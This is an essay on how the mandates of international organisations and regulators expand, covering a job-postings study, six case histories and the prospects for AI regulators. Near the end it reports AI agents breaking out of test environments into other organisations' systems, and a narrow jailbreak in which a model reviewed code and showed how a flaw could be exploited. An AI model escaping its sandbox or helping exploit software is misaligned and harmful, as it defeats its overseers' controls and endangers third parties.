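Mandates can also expand when the words in a charter take on broader meanings. "Security" once meant safety from invading armies. As Barnett and Finnemore recount, officials of international organisations argued that it also covers economic, environmental and political threats to individuals. The UN Security Council classed human rights abuses in apartheid South Africa as threats to security, and widespread abuses elsewhere later became grounds for UN intervention, neither of which required amending the UN Charter.

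How broadly a mandate can be interpreted depends on how specifically its founders wrote it. *A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) contrasts bodies whose contracts specify a task closely, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement, with open-ended ventures such as the European Union. Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Union act where the treaties give it no specific power, if the action is necessary for one of their objectives. Every government in the Council must agree, and so must the European Parliament. Reinterpreting a broad term in a mandate usually requires no such vote.

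### A test using job advertisements

Most of these accounts can explain almost any expansion after the fact. Their predictions differ more clearly when the state most important to a governance body loses interest in a subject.

| Explanation | Where a body expands | What follows if its most powerful member loses interest |
|---|---|---|
| Officials seek budgets | Wherever money is available | Officials drop the work or find another funder |
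| Officials follow professional norms | Wherever their training leads them | The work continues while they believe in it |
| One task needs another | Into tasks on which its present work depends | The work continues, because the dependence remains |
| Crises leave powers behind | Into whatever the emergency seemed to require | Some powers stay in law |
| Tools find new uses | Wherever an existing system is cheap to reuse | Reuse continues while it stays cheap |
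| Words stretch | Anywhere the wording allows | No clear prediction, since wording gives permission without a motive |

The strongest test so far is *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (2026) by Qi Liu, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, who collected 630,500 job postings from 234 international organisations, dated 2007 to 2024. Job postings show what an organisation's managers pay people to do, which can differ from what states asked for in its charter. For example, the formal tasks of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, have barely changed in decades, but its postings show a declining focus on education. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, about 40 per cent of the advertised work concerns subjects other than energy, such as using nuclear techniques to develop new seeds.

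Liu classified 3,106 postings by hand, trained a language model on them and had it assign the rest to 27 subjects. A posting that covers farming, development and trade counts as a third of a job in each. Averaging a body's postings from one quarter shows how it divided its new work at that time.

Liu used difference-in-differences to test whether a particular event caused a body to widen its work. Suppose a development bank's postings devote 4 per cent of their content to digital subjects before ChatGPT appears and 12 per cent afterwards, a rise of 8 percentage points. Over the same period, the share at an animal health bureau, whose work has little to do with chatbots, rises from 1 to 3 per cent. Something other than ChatGPT probably caused that 2-point rise, and it probably affected the bank too. The method subtracts those 2 points from the bank's 8 and attributes the remaining 6 to ChatGPT.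 This is valid only if the two shares would have changed by the same amount without ChatGPT.

Liu ran the comparison separately for bodies whose main principal, the member state with the largest economy, had begun to care about the subject and for bodies whose main principal had not. Liu mostly judged this by whether the state's speeches at the UN General Assembly mentioned the subject more often than before. For the final comparison, Liu took Donald Trump's election in 2016 as a sign that the United States had lost interest in climate change, and compared bodies led by the United States with bodies led by other states.

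| Event | Bodies | Change in the work they advertised |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | 48 whose main principal gave AI more priority | Telecommunications and AI up 23.7 percentage points |
| The same | Those whose main principal did not | No significant change |
| Climate negotiations before the Paris Agreement, 2015 | 43 whose main principal gave climate more priority | Climate work up 27.5 per cent |
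| The same | Those whose main principal did not | No significant change |
| Trump's election, November 2016 | 11 development bodies led by the United States | Climate down 26.14 percentage points within a year |
| The same | All 38 bodies led by the United States | Climate down 8.61 points, not statistically significant |

Liu estimates that the increase after the Paris negotiations averaged 121 climate staff at each of the 43 bodies. Most of their climate posts were mid-level or senior and were not short-term, so managers were probably doing more than sending a signal.

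The main principals don't seem to have ordered these changes. Liu checked 342,812 records of earmarked contributions, which donors restrict to a particular use. Bodies that received more money for climate work did not advertise more climate work over the next three years. In 14 interviews, staff described senior managers who guessed what the main principal would value and acted before being told to. At the Caribbean Development Bank, many members and officials wanted more projects with private companies, but Canada was not interested and the idea struggled. Canada did care about gender equality, and the bank's work on it grew.

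Managers sometimes guess wrong or go too far. The United States has repeatedly accused the International Monetary Fund (IMF) of mission creep, even under President Biden, who supported international cooperation on climate change. A former IMF leader told Liu that the Fund's mandate had not changed, only what counted as "macro-critical", or crucial to a whole economy.

An earlier draft, *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2025), compares these results with the rival theories. If states simply gave orders, managers would not start new work themselves or go further than their members wanted. If norms and expertise alone drove expansion, it would not follow the priorities of one powerful state. Liu concludes that officials initiate expansion and the main principal's priorities determine its direction. This keeps Niskanen's view that officials are ambitious, but makes their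 ambition depend on who oversees them.

### Do mandates always grow?

If Liu is right, international bodies do not always expand when they get the chance. The development bodies advertised much less climate work in 2017 than in 2016, although climate change was no less of a problem and they had the staff, data and vocabulary to keep working on it. This is hard to reconcile with automatic spillover, or with the idea that officials keep every task they acquire.

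The evidence from job postings is less damaging to Higgs, because his ratchet concerns powers and a posting shows only what a new employee will do. When a development bank stops hiring climate economists, its board may leave every climate policy in place, and a later president who cares about climate could use them. The American law of 1917 would hardly have shown up in job postings before 1933. Staffing could therefore rise and fall with politics while legal powers only accumulate.

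Job postings also can't show whether a body as a whole has grown. Liu measures shares, which add up to 100 per cent, so more work on one subject always appears as less on another. Work may have roughly shifted in this way, since total staff at UN organisations grew by only about 3 per cent a year, and one interviewee complained that new climate economists were replacing traditional macroeconomists. But a body that doubled its staff and kept the same mix of subjects would appear unchanged.

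Postings also don't show who approved the work. Liu names the European Banking Authority among the bodies that expanded after ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, two months after the release, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act came into force and gave that agency and two others formal duties to oversee important technology suppliers to financial firms. Some of the increase in digital work could therefore be openly legislated expansion. Liu found that the result held after excluding the European Commission, which has its own AI office, but that check still included the three agencies.

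There are other reasons for caution about the AI result:

- Almost all of the 48 bodies are European, so it is hard to separate the interest of their main principals from anything else that happened in Europe at the time.
- Across all organisations, AI itself took up well under 1 per cent of advertised work, so most of the 23.7 points must be broader digital work.
- American, Chinese and Indonesian speeches also mentioned AI, but Liu classed all three countries as not giving priority to international AI governance. The reasons are plausible, but the United States is the largest economy in a great many organisations, so the result depends partly on this judgement.
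- In a check without a control group, the immediate jump was between 10.7 and 27.8 points, depending on which quarters Liu included. The lowest estimate was not statistically significant.

The control group for the Paris comparison had only four members, including a cancer research agency and a commission on missing persons. One unusual hiring round at any of them could shift the estimate. The estimate for bodies with an indifferent principal is also much less precise than the estimate for the others, so there could have been a real increase despite the finding of "no significant change".

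Using the largest economy to identify the main principal is also a problem. The Asian Development Bank is Liu's leading example of a body that embraced climate work, and Liu's explanation stresses Japan's influence over it. But the statistical analysis counts the bank as American-led because the United States has the larger economy. If Japan has more influence there, the analysis treats the wrong government as the main principal.

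These problems make the exact effect sizes doubtful. The direction is more believable, because bodies expanded on two subjects when their principal's interest rose, and a smaller group contracted when that interest fell. The contraction is more informative because few other accounts predict it, but it rests on 11 bodies and one election.

### The bodies nobody writes about

Liu's study also usefully includes organisations that did nothing remarkable. Most of what people believe about mandates comes from case studies, and authors choose cases where something notable happened. Expanding mandates have common names, such as "mission creep" and "function creep", but there is no common name for an agency keeping to its original task for decades.

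Studying mostly the agencies that expanded can make expansion look far more common than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 agencies expand well beyond their original task and 80 don't. If scholars write about half of the agencies that expanded and one in twenty of the rest, there will be ten studies of expansion and four of restraint. A reader would conclude that about 70 per cent of agencies expand, when the true figure is 20 per cent. Haas developed his theory from a single community that had just expanded from coal and steel into a general common market, which helps to explain why the theory fared badly when that expansion stopped.

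Refusals are especially easy to miss because an agency that turns down a task leaves little to study. The political scientist James Q. Wilson recounts in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades, kept it out of drug enforcement, partly because he feared the work would corrupt his agents.

The remedy is to choose the sample before knowing which bodies grew. Hooghe and colleagues did this with 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. They describe a body's membership, range of policies and type of contract as "institutionally sticky", but still find that some bodies take on new policies. The *Online appendix for "A Theory of International Organization"* (2019) restates their explanation that a sense of community among the members makes this easier. On this view, the European Union, the most studied case, is a poor guide to a body with a single technical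 task and members who share little else.

Liu's sample is broad, but it could include only organisations that advertise jobs. It therefore omits the Benelux Union, which has 49 staff, and probably many others that are little more than a treaty and an office. Such bodies have few people to reassign, so they may be the least likely to expand. The sample also omits organisations that closed before 2007. If some of them closed because their task had ended and they never found another, the sample will overstate how much international organisations expand.

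There is also a bias in the opposite direction. People notice expansion when someone objects, and the gradual kind that Koops describes may not draw any objection. A schools unit that grew out of an extra page on a form, as in the AI Safety Office example, might never appear in a case study. Once the unit began to hire, someone could probably learn of it from job postings, but only if they were reading the agency's postings when nobody suspected it of expanding.

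## How did mandates widen in other regimes?

Unlike job postings, individual histories can show who agreed to a change. The six cases below show what the founders asked for, what others added and how, who agreed, and whether anyone later reversed the additions. Five of the six were chosen because the mandate expanded, so they are not a representative sample.

### Somalia

On 24 April 1992 the UN Security Council agreed to send 50 observers to Mogadishu to monitor a ceasefire in Somalia's civil war. Militias kept looting food aid during a famine. On 3 December the Council authorised an American-led force to use "all necessary means" to make relief work safe. On 26 March 1993 it gave a new UN force the much larger task of disarming the militias and helping Somalis rebuild their police, political institutions and economy. Gunmen killed about two dozen Pakistani peacekeepers on 5 June. The next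 day the Council authorised the arrest of those responsible, and foreign troops were soon hunting Mohamed Farah Aidid, a faction leader.

The columnist Jim Hoagland had used the phrase "mission creep" in the *Washington Post* that April, before the hunt began. The Council voted unanimously for each of these steps in less than 14 months, although the phrase suggests that nobody decided anything. By the definitions used here, the original case of mission creep was mandate expansion by open decision, not mandate drift.

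There was less consent outside the Council. Somalia had no government that could consent, although 15 factions signed a disarmament agreement in Addis Ababa on 27 March 1993. The American special forces who arrived in August to capture Aidid answered to US commanders, not to the UN. The two houses of Congress never agreed on a resolution authorising the operation.

Supporters of the wider task argued that food convoys would need armed guards indefinitely if the militias kept their weapons. Critics replied that the UN had taken sides in a war without the troops to win it. After eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu on 3 and 4 October 1993, the expansion was quickly reversed. Congress cut off money for most of the operation after 31 March 1994. The Council suspended the arrests in November 1993 and gave up disarming militias by force in February 1994. The last UN troops left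 in March 1995.

### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF's founders wanted it to promote monetary cooperation, oversee a system of fixed exchange rates and make short-term loans. After the fixed rates collapsed, the members amended the founding treaty in 1978 to let each country choose its own exchange rate arrangements and to require the Fund to monitor the results. The Fund calls this monitoring surveillance, and it consists mainly of regular reviews of each member's economy.

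The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024) examined how those reviews came to cover climate change and gender. The treaty's wording on the mandate has not changed since 1978. The later expansions came from the Executive Board, whose directors represent the member states.

| Year | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Treaty amendment | Surveillance of members' exchange rate policies |
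| 2007 | Board decision | Financial sector policies, alongside exchange rate, monetary and fiscal policies |
| 2012 | Board decision | Any other policy that can significantly influence a country's stability |
| 2018–19 | Board-approved strategies | Governance and corruption; social spending |
| 2021 | Board-approved strategies | Climate change; digital money |
| 2022 | Board-approved strategy and a new lending facility | Gender; long-term loans for climate and pandemic risks |

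According to the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, the Fund wanted stronger surveillance in the mid-2000s but did not consider a treaty amendment practical. An amendment needs the support of three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block one alone. A Board decision on surveillance needs only a majority of the votes cast.

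The 2012 decision relied on a test the Fund calls "macrocriticality". A policy is macrocritical if it can significantly influence a country's balance of payments or its domestic stability, now or in future. Gender issues can easily meet this test. If law or custom keeps a third of a country's women out of paid work, the country produces less, collects less tax and has more trouble repaying its debts. But similar reasoning applies to schools, hospitals and roads. Liu quotes an Australian Treasury paper that described the difficulty as "knowing when to stop".

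The term began as a restriction. Boughton (2024), in *Interpreting and Amending the IMF Mandate, 1944–2011*, traces it to a 2002 review of the conditions the Fund attaches to its loans. The conditions had multiplied, and the review tried to limit them to measures of critical importance to a borrower's programme. A condition had to be necessary for a specific goal, such as closing a budget deficit within three years. In surveillance, a subject only has to matter to the economy, so the term excludes much less.

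The Fund's climate strategy identified 60 vulnerable countries for which adapting to climate change seemed macrocritical. But according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the strategy also called managing the move away from fossil fuels "a macrocritical policy challenge for almost every IMF member". A test that almost every country meets does little to limit where the Fund works, although it may still limit what staff discuss there.

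For social spending, digital money, climate and gender, the Board approved only the general terms of each strategy, while the published documents described ambitious plans in detail. The Managing Director, who heads the Fund's staff, initiated all five strategies. The Board held 20 informal and 8 formal meetings on them, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that many directors thought it hard to change course once the process had started. Management also consulted some directors privately but not others. As of the 2024 review, nobody had ruled that any of the newer subjects was no longer macrocritical.

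Despite this expansion, the Fund's budget, adjusted for inflation, was almost the same in 2023 as in 2003. The Board agreed to an increase in 2021, but a smaller one than management had asked for. Staff therefore covered more subjects with similar resources, and coverage became uneven.

#### American objections and the Fund's defence

Washington's complaints came from both parties. On 7 September 2023, Jay Shambaugh, a Treasury official under President Biden, argued in *Remarks at the Center for Global Development on the IMF* that the Fund should not be "experts on climate issues" and should leave such expertise to the World Bank and others. He did not use the phrase "mission creep", and he still supported loans for countries whose climate risks threatened their balance of payments.

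President Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went much further. Axios' *Bessent demands fixes at IMF and World Bank* (2025) reports that he accused the Fund of spending "disproportionate time and resources" on climate change, gender and social issues in a speech on 23 April 2025. A year later he asked the Fund to stop this work, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), which monitors the IMF and World Bank.

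The Fund's best defence of its climate work is that members wanted it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF and Climate Change* (2026) found that most national authorities wanted at least as much climate work as in the previous five years, and that poor countries valued it most. But members with about a third of the Fund's quotas, which largely determine votes, wanted less. The United States holds roughly 17 per cent of quotas, so even if it is in this group, other members with about the same combined weight also wanted less.

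The evaluators also found no significant crowding out of other work. But in 2024 they had reported that the Fund couldn't systematically track how much staff time each policy area took, so both this finding and Bessent's complaint are hard to check for the earlier years. According to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2026), a record of the Board's 27 May discussion, a few directors still thought the climate strategy might have displaced core work, but most wanted continued support for the strategy.

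Another defence comes from the Fund's own history. Before the 1990s it did not regularly assess whether members' banks were sound. Crises in Sweden, Mexico and East Asia showed that a banking collapse could wreck an economy whose exchange rate and budget had looked sound, and in 2007 the Board made financial policy a core subject. Few people would now call this mission creep. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bessent himself listed financial surveillance among the Fund's core responsibilities. He also wanted more analysis of how governments' "non-market policies" contribute to global imbalances, so his objection is partly about which subjects the Fund should expand to cover.

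Whether the Fund's mandate drifted depends on who counts as having granted it. The member states never voted to add climate or gender to the treaty, but the treaty gives the Fund wide power to interpret its own mandate, and the states' representatives on the Board used that power. The evaluators found the expansion lawful, and the Board welcomed that finding in the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024). The case of the AI Safety Office's director raises the same difficulty, since she had authority to move a threshold but perhaps not for her purpose.

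By October 2026 the Fund was partly scaling back its work. Bessent credited it with "getting back to basics", while the Fund's evaluators warned that cuts might weaken services that members wanted. The 2012 decision still lets the Fund take up any macrocritical subject, so a future Managing Director could expand the climate work again without a new mandate.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The leaders of the G7, seven large industrial democracies, created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in the drugs section of their declaration at the Paris summit in July 1989. They asked it to assess existing cooperation against money laundering (disguising criminal profits as legitimate income) and to consider further measures. In 1990 it published 40 recommendations, including that banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

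Its members widened the mandate several times:

- In 1996 they revised the recommendations so that countries should outlaw the laundering of profits from serious crimes generally, not only from drugs.
- On 29 and 30 October 2001, seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September, they met in Washington, added terrorist financing to the task force's mission and issued eight special recommendations on it.
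- In 2008 their ministers approved a mandate that allowed for new threats such as proliferation financing, which means paying for the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In February 2012 they added a recommendation on sanctions against it.

The task force moved quickly in 2001 in good part because of earlier preparation. The UN General Assembly had adopted a treaty against terrorist financing in December 1999, but only four states had ratified it by the time of the attacks. In the first of its new recommendations, the task force called on countries to ratify and implement the treaty. It also already had a staff, a set of standards and a procedure for checking whether countries followed them.

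People who defend the expansion point out that drug traffickers, terrorists and weapons buyers all use banks, and that a bank can run several checks on a customer at once. But checks designed to find millions in drug profits could easily miss terrorist financing, which may involve small sums of legally obtained money. The American commission on the 2001 attacks estimated that the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000, spread over several years and many ordinary transactions.

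The expansion also harmed people who had done nothing wrong. Banks that feared penalties sometimes dropped whole groups of customers instead of assessing each one. In 2013 the British bank Barclays moved to close the accounts of Dahabshiil, a money-transfer firm that many Somali families relied on. One of the 2001 recommendations described charities as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, and some governments used it to justify broad restrictions on them. In 2016 the task force removed that description and told governments to concentrate on the charities actually at risk. The change corrected one measure but kept terrorist financing within the mandate.

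The task force works by consensus, so all its members agreed to these expansions. But it has only about 40 members, while more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Most of those jurisdictions had no vote in Washington in 2001. The recommendations are not legally binding, but a country that ignores them may end up on a public list of jurisdictions with weak controls, which can make foreign banks reluctant to deal with it.

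Governments at first gave the task force a limited term, which they renewed every few years. In April 2019, ministers made its mandate open-ended.

### The US committee on foreign investment

In the early 1970s, oil exporters had large new sums to invest, and some Americans feared that they would buy up important companies. On 7 May 1975 President Gerald Ford issued an executive order creating the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), made up of senior officials from several departments. Its job was to monitor the effects of foreign investment and review investments that might have major implications for the national interest. It couldn't block investments, and it met only ten times between 1975 and 1980.

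The powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States grew mainly through legislation, usually after a controversial deal. In 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy most of Fairchild Semiconductor, an American chipmaker, but withdrew after political opposition. In August 1988 Congress gave the president power to block foreign takeovers that threatened national security, and President Ronald Reagan delegated the reviews to the committee that December. In 2006 a company owned by the government of Dubai bought the operator of terminals at several American ports. The purchase caused an uproar, and in 2007 Congress established the committee by statute and directed it to consider critical infrastructure.

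Until 2018 the committee could generally review a foreign investment in an American business only if it gave the investor control. A law signed on 13 August of that year also let the committee review some minority stakes, of any size, in businesses that work with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For example, if a foreign investor buys 4 per cent of a company developing advanced chips and gets a seat on its board, the committee can review the investment. It normally cannot review a 4 per cent stake that comes with no special rights or access. The law also covered purchases of land near military bases.

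Supporters of the change argued that an investor could learn a start-up's secrets without controlling the company. Chinese investors had been buying small stakes in American technology companies, which the old rules mostly did not cover. The expansion had a clear democratic mandate, since the House of Representatives passed its version of the bill by 400 votes to 2.

Congress has never precisely defined "national security", so officials can broaden the work of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States without a new law. Critics' strongest complaints are about this gap. In 2019 the committee pressed the Chinese company Kunlun to sell Grindr, a dating app, because of the personal information it held about its users. That decision is easy to defend, since a foreign intelligence service could use such information for blackmail. On 3 January 2025 President Biden blocked the purchase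 of U.S. Steel by Nippon Steel, a company from an allied country, after the committee failed to agree. President Trump allowed the deal in June 2025 on conditions that included special powers for the US government over the company. Many economists thought domestic politics influenced both presidents' decisions.

Congress has never withdrawn any of the committee's main powers. Reviews mostly burden foreign buyers, who can't vote, and the owners of the few companies they want to buy. A member of Congress who proposed weaker reviews would also be blamed for the next bad deal.

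### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA began work in 1957 under a statute that gave it two tasks, to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help did not serve military purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, greatly enlarged the second task by requiring member countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In practice, inspectors mostly checked the material and sites that governments had declared.

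Iraq exposed the weakness of this approach. It was a party to the treaty and admitted inspectors, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that it had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the research complex they had been visiting.

The agency first tried to make better use of its existing powers. In February 1992 its 35-member Board of Governors reaffirmed that inspectors could request special inspections at undeclared sites. A year later the agency requested access to two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused despite the agency's legal right to make the request, and on 12 March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

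The agency's staff then sorted possible improvements into those that existing agreements allowed and those that needed new consent. The agency began introducing the first group in 1995, including swabbing for traces of nuclear material at places inspectors were already entitled to visit. For wider access it drew up a Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved on 15 May 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on far more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of certain equipment. It must also let inspectors visit any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two.

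The wider powers apply only in states that have brought a protocol into force, so they took effect slowly at first. The countries that then belonged to the European Union brought theirs into force together on 30 April 2004, almost seven years after the Board's vote. About 140 states now have a protocol in force.

Brazil is among the states that have refused to sign the IAEA's Additional Protocol. Its officials argue that countries without nuclear weapons have already accepted enough obligations, while the nuclear powers have done too little to disarm. Brazil also wants to protect the design of its enrichment technology. The case for the protocol is that inspecting only declared material can't reveal undeclared material, which matters most if a government is cheating.

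States sometimes accept a protocol under pressure. Since 2011 the main exporters of nuclear technology have generally required buyers to have one before selling them enrichment equipment, though they allow an alternative that suits Brazil and Argentina. But a state can still refuse the protocol and buy elsewhere or do without the equipment.

Requiring consent also lets a state change its mind. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from January 2016 under its nuclear agreement with the major powers. It stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left that agreement. The states with the most to hide are also the most likely to refuse voluntary expansion. Syria never accepted a protocol, and in 2011 the agency concluded that a building Israel had bombed there in 2007 was very likely an undeclared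 nuclear reactor.

### An agency that Congress abolished

The Civil Aeronautics Board had far more power over its industry than any of these bodies had at the start, and it later lost nearly all of that power. Congress set up a regulator for the young airline industry in 1938, which became the board in a 1940 reorganisation. Airlines needed the board's permission to fly between states, and the board controlled their routes and fares. These controls were meant to prevent ruinous competition and build a stable national network. The board admitted no new major airline in four decades.

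Defenders of the Civil Aeronautics Board argued that without it, airlines would abandon small towns and perhaps neglect safety. Part of the evidence against the board was a comparison that a regulator's opponents can rarely make, between regulated companies and similar unregulated ones. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control and charged roughly half as much as regulated airlines did for similar distances. Senator Edward Kennedy publicised this comparison at hearings in 1975.

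The board's own leaders then began to dismantle its rules. Its chairman from 1977, the economist Alfred Kahn, approved discount fares, made it easier for airlines to enter new routes and supported a law to end most of the board's powers. This is some evidence against the view that officials always seek bigger budgets, although Kahn was a career academic and could return to academia.

President Jimmy Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978. It removed the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over domestic routes at the end of 1981 and over domestic fares a year later, and it abolished the board on 1 January 1985. Because the law set the end date, the board's supporters would have needed a new act of Congress to save it.

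Some of the board's work continued after it was abolished. The Department of Transportation took over international routes and consumer protection, and another agency had long handled safety rules. The 1978 law that abolished the board also created a subsidy for flights to small towns, which was intended to last ten years. Congress extended the subsidy in 1987 and removed the time limit in 1996, and the programme still exists.

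### Comparing the routes

| Expansion | Route | How long it took | Who agreed | Later undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests in Somalia, 1993 | Emergency vote | One day after the ambush | The Security Council | Yes, within six months |
| Terrorist financing, 2001 | Emergency agreement | Seven weeks after the attacks | The task force's members | No |
| IMF climate strategy, 2021 | Reinterpretation | Nine years after the 2012 decision | The Executive Board, in general terms | Partly, by scaling back |
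| CFIUS and minority stakes, 2018 | Statute | Nine months after legislators introduced the bill | Congress and the president | No |
| Wider IAEA access, 1997 | Voluntary protocol | Six years after the discoveries in Iraq | Each state for itself | Only by individual states |

The protocol has the clearest record of consent, because anyone can look up which states accepted it and when. The American statutes are almost as clear, although they record the consent of Congress and not of the foreign investors they affect. The IMF's record is the hardest to interpret. The Board made decisions at every stage, but a reader of the 2012 decision could hardly have predicted a gender strategy ten years later, and the Board did not endorse the strategy's details.

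None of the five is a clear case of mandate drift, though the IMF comes closest. People often call mandate expansions "creep" even when somebody voted for them. If a legislature requires a vote for every expansion, there will be a clear record of who was responsible, but the regulator may still end up with a very broad mandate.

Emergencies produced the fastest decisions, but in both cases a small group had the power to decide. The Security Council has 15 members, and the task force had about 30 in 2001. A new treaty among all the countries affected would have taken years. Speed did not determine how long the new powers lasted, since the Council gave up the hunt for Aidid within months, while the rules on terrorist financing have lasted 25 years.

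A more plausible explanation for that difference is who bore the burden and who had the power to end the mandate. In Somalia, American deaths were shown on television, and the US government could end its part in the operation on its own by bringing its soldiers home. The financial rules are now part of national laws and banks' computer systems around the world, and their costs are spread over millions of customers who mostly don't know the task force exists. Even if its members deleted the recommendations, most of the national laws would remain. Airline regulation was easier to end because Congress alone could repeal it and passengers could see cheaper fares in California.

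A mandate widened by reinterpretation is easy to narrow in practice but hard to narrow for good. The IMF can assign its economists to other work without amending anything, but the flexible wording that allowed the expansion would remain. Expansion by statute is harder to reverse, but the reversal is more likely to last. The committee on foreign investment can't go back to monitoring unless Congress repeals several laws, but if Congress did so, the committee could not recover its powers by reinterpreting its founding order.

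## Is the mandate of AI regulators likely to expand?

The IMF took decades to expand its work into climate and gender, and most of the public bodies that oversee AI are about three years old or younger. Forecasts of their growth therefore rest more on argument than on history. In Hyperdimensional in 2024, Dean Ball made the most detailed case that AI regulators' mandates are likely to expand. He was writing about California's SB 1047, which never became law. Ball thought that an agency that regulates AI models, rather than people's conduct with them, "almost guarantees" obstacles to many beneficial uses in the long run.

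### Ball's argument

Ball assumes that within 10 to 20 years AI will threaten the economic interests of well-connected groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that these groups can put pressure on regulators, either directly or through politicians. In his view, the FBI and other established agencies would step in if AI caused real disasters. Otherwise, a new agency's staff would have little to do except file safety paperwork, and they would want to show that they were useful.

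Suppose many parents start using AI to teach their children at home, and state schools lose pupils. The teachers' unions complain to legislators, who turn to the AI agency because it knows the most about the models used for the lessons. The agency has no authority over schooling, but it can reread a developer's safety certificate, decide that the assurances are too weak, and demand records or encourage a lawsuit. The legislators are pleased and give it more staff and wider powers. If the tutoring products are fine-tuned models, the agency can also bring them under its control by lowering the compute threshold.

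Ball supported SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, in 2025 because the abilities of new reasoning models had impressed him. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he later announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team. He now has a professional interest in the question that he did not have in 2024.

### How well the premises hold

The assumption about threatened professions is the safest. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with support from the state's association of social workers. Reports of chatbots giving harmful advice were also a good reason for the ban, so the association's support doesn't prove that the profession acted out of self-interest. But no AI agency was involved. Legislators passed the law, and the department that already licenses therapists enforces it.

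Political pressure on regulators is just as real, but it comes from several sides. One of Ball's readers replied on Hyperdimensional that technology companies also have lobbyists and could threaten to leave California. Ball answered that leaving would not help, because the bill covered anyone who distributed a model in the state. He conceded that the industry might well capture the agency, since fees from AI companies would pay its staff. The second premise therefore implies that an agency will yield to political pressure, but not which side it will favor.

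Ball's weakest premise so far is that the agency would be idle. Ball considers a world where disasters happen and the police handle them, and a world where there are no disasters and the agency has nothing to do. In 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. These incidents fell well short of mass casualties, but they required expert investigation, and a specialised agency would have had plenty of work within its original task.

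Ball was right that the draft's fine-tuning threshold gave the agency the means to expand its mandate. But the bill's drafters chose to write it that way, and California's legislators later kept the power to change SB 53's definitions for themselves.

Ball's conclusion is also stronger than his premises allow. If each of the four steps had an independent 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance of all four coming true would be 41 per cent. However, the risk accumulates over time, which supports his case. An agency with a 10 per cent chance of being diverted in any one year has an 88 per cent chance of being diverted at least once in 20 years. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest a serious long-run risk that depends heavily on how legislators write the law.

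### The export order of June 2026

The largest American intervention so far did not come from an AI agency. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and disclaimed mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order also planned a government benchmark to determine when a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. The benchmark could have become an escalation trigger, but officials acted ten days later without one.

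On 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying, so the export restriction also cut off domestic users.

The government acted because it feared that users could get around the models' guardrails, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence of only one narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly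 Inference*, the model in one case also showed how someone could exploit a flaw. Officials may have known of something worse, but their letter gave no details and they did not publish it.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export law as the directive's probable legal basis. The law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

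If officials did use the weapons clause but were worried about software flaws, they stretched a power beyond the purpose Congress gave it, which would be mandate drift. If they had evidence that the models could help with weapons, the order would be a lawful, though very broad, use of an existing power. Outsiders can't tell which happened without seeing the letter.

On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had added safeguards, and Steptoe reports that the department's own AI laboratory tested Anthropic's new filter. But it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration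 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), so another developer in the same position would not know what to fix.

### Licensing in practice?

On the day Commerce partly cleared Mythos, OpenAI announced that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of organisations, at the government's request. Steptoe puts the number at about 20 and notes that there was no public list and no way to apply. OpenAI agreed to the restriction but objected to the process as a long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

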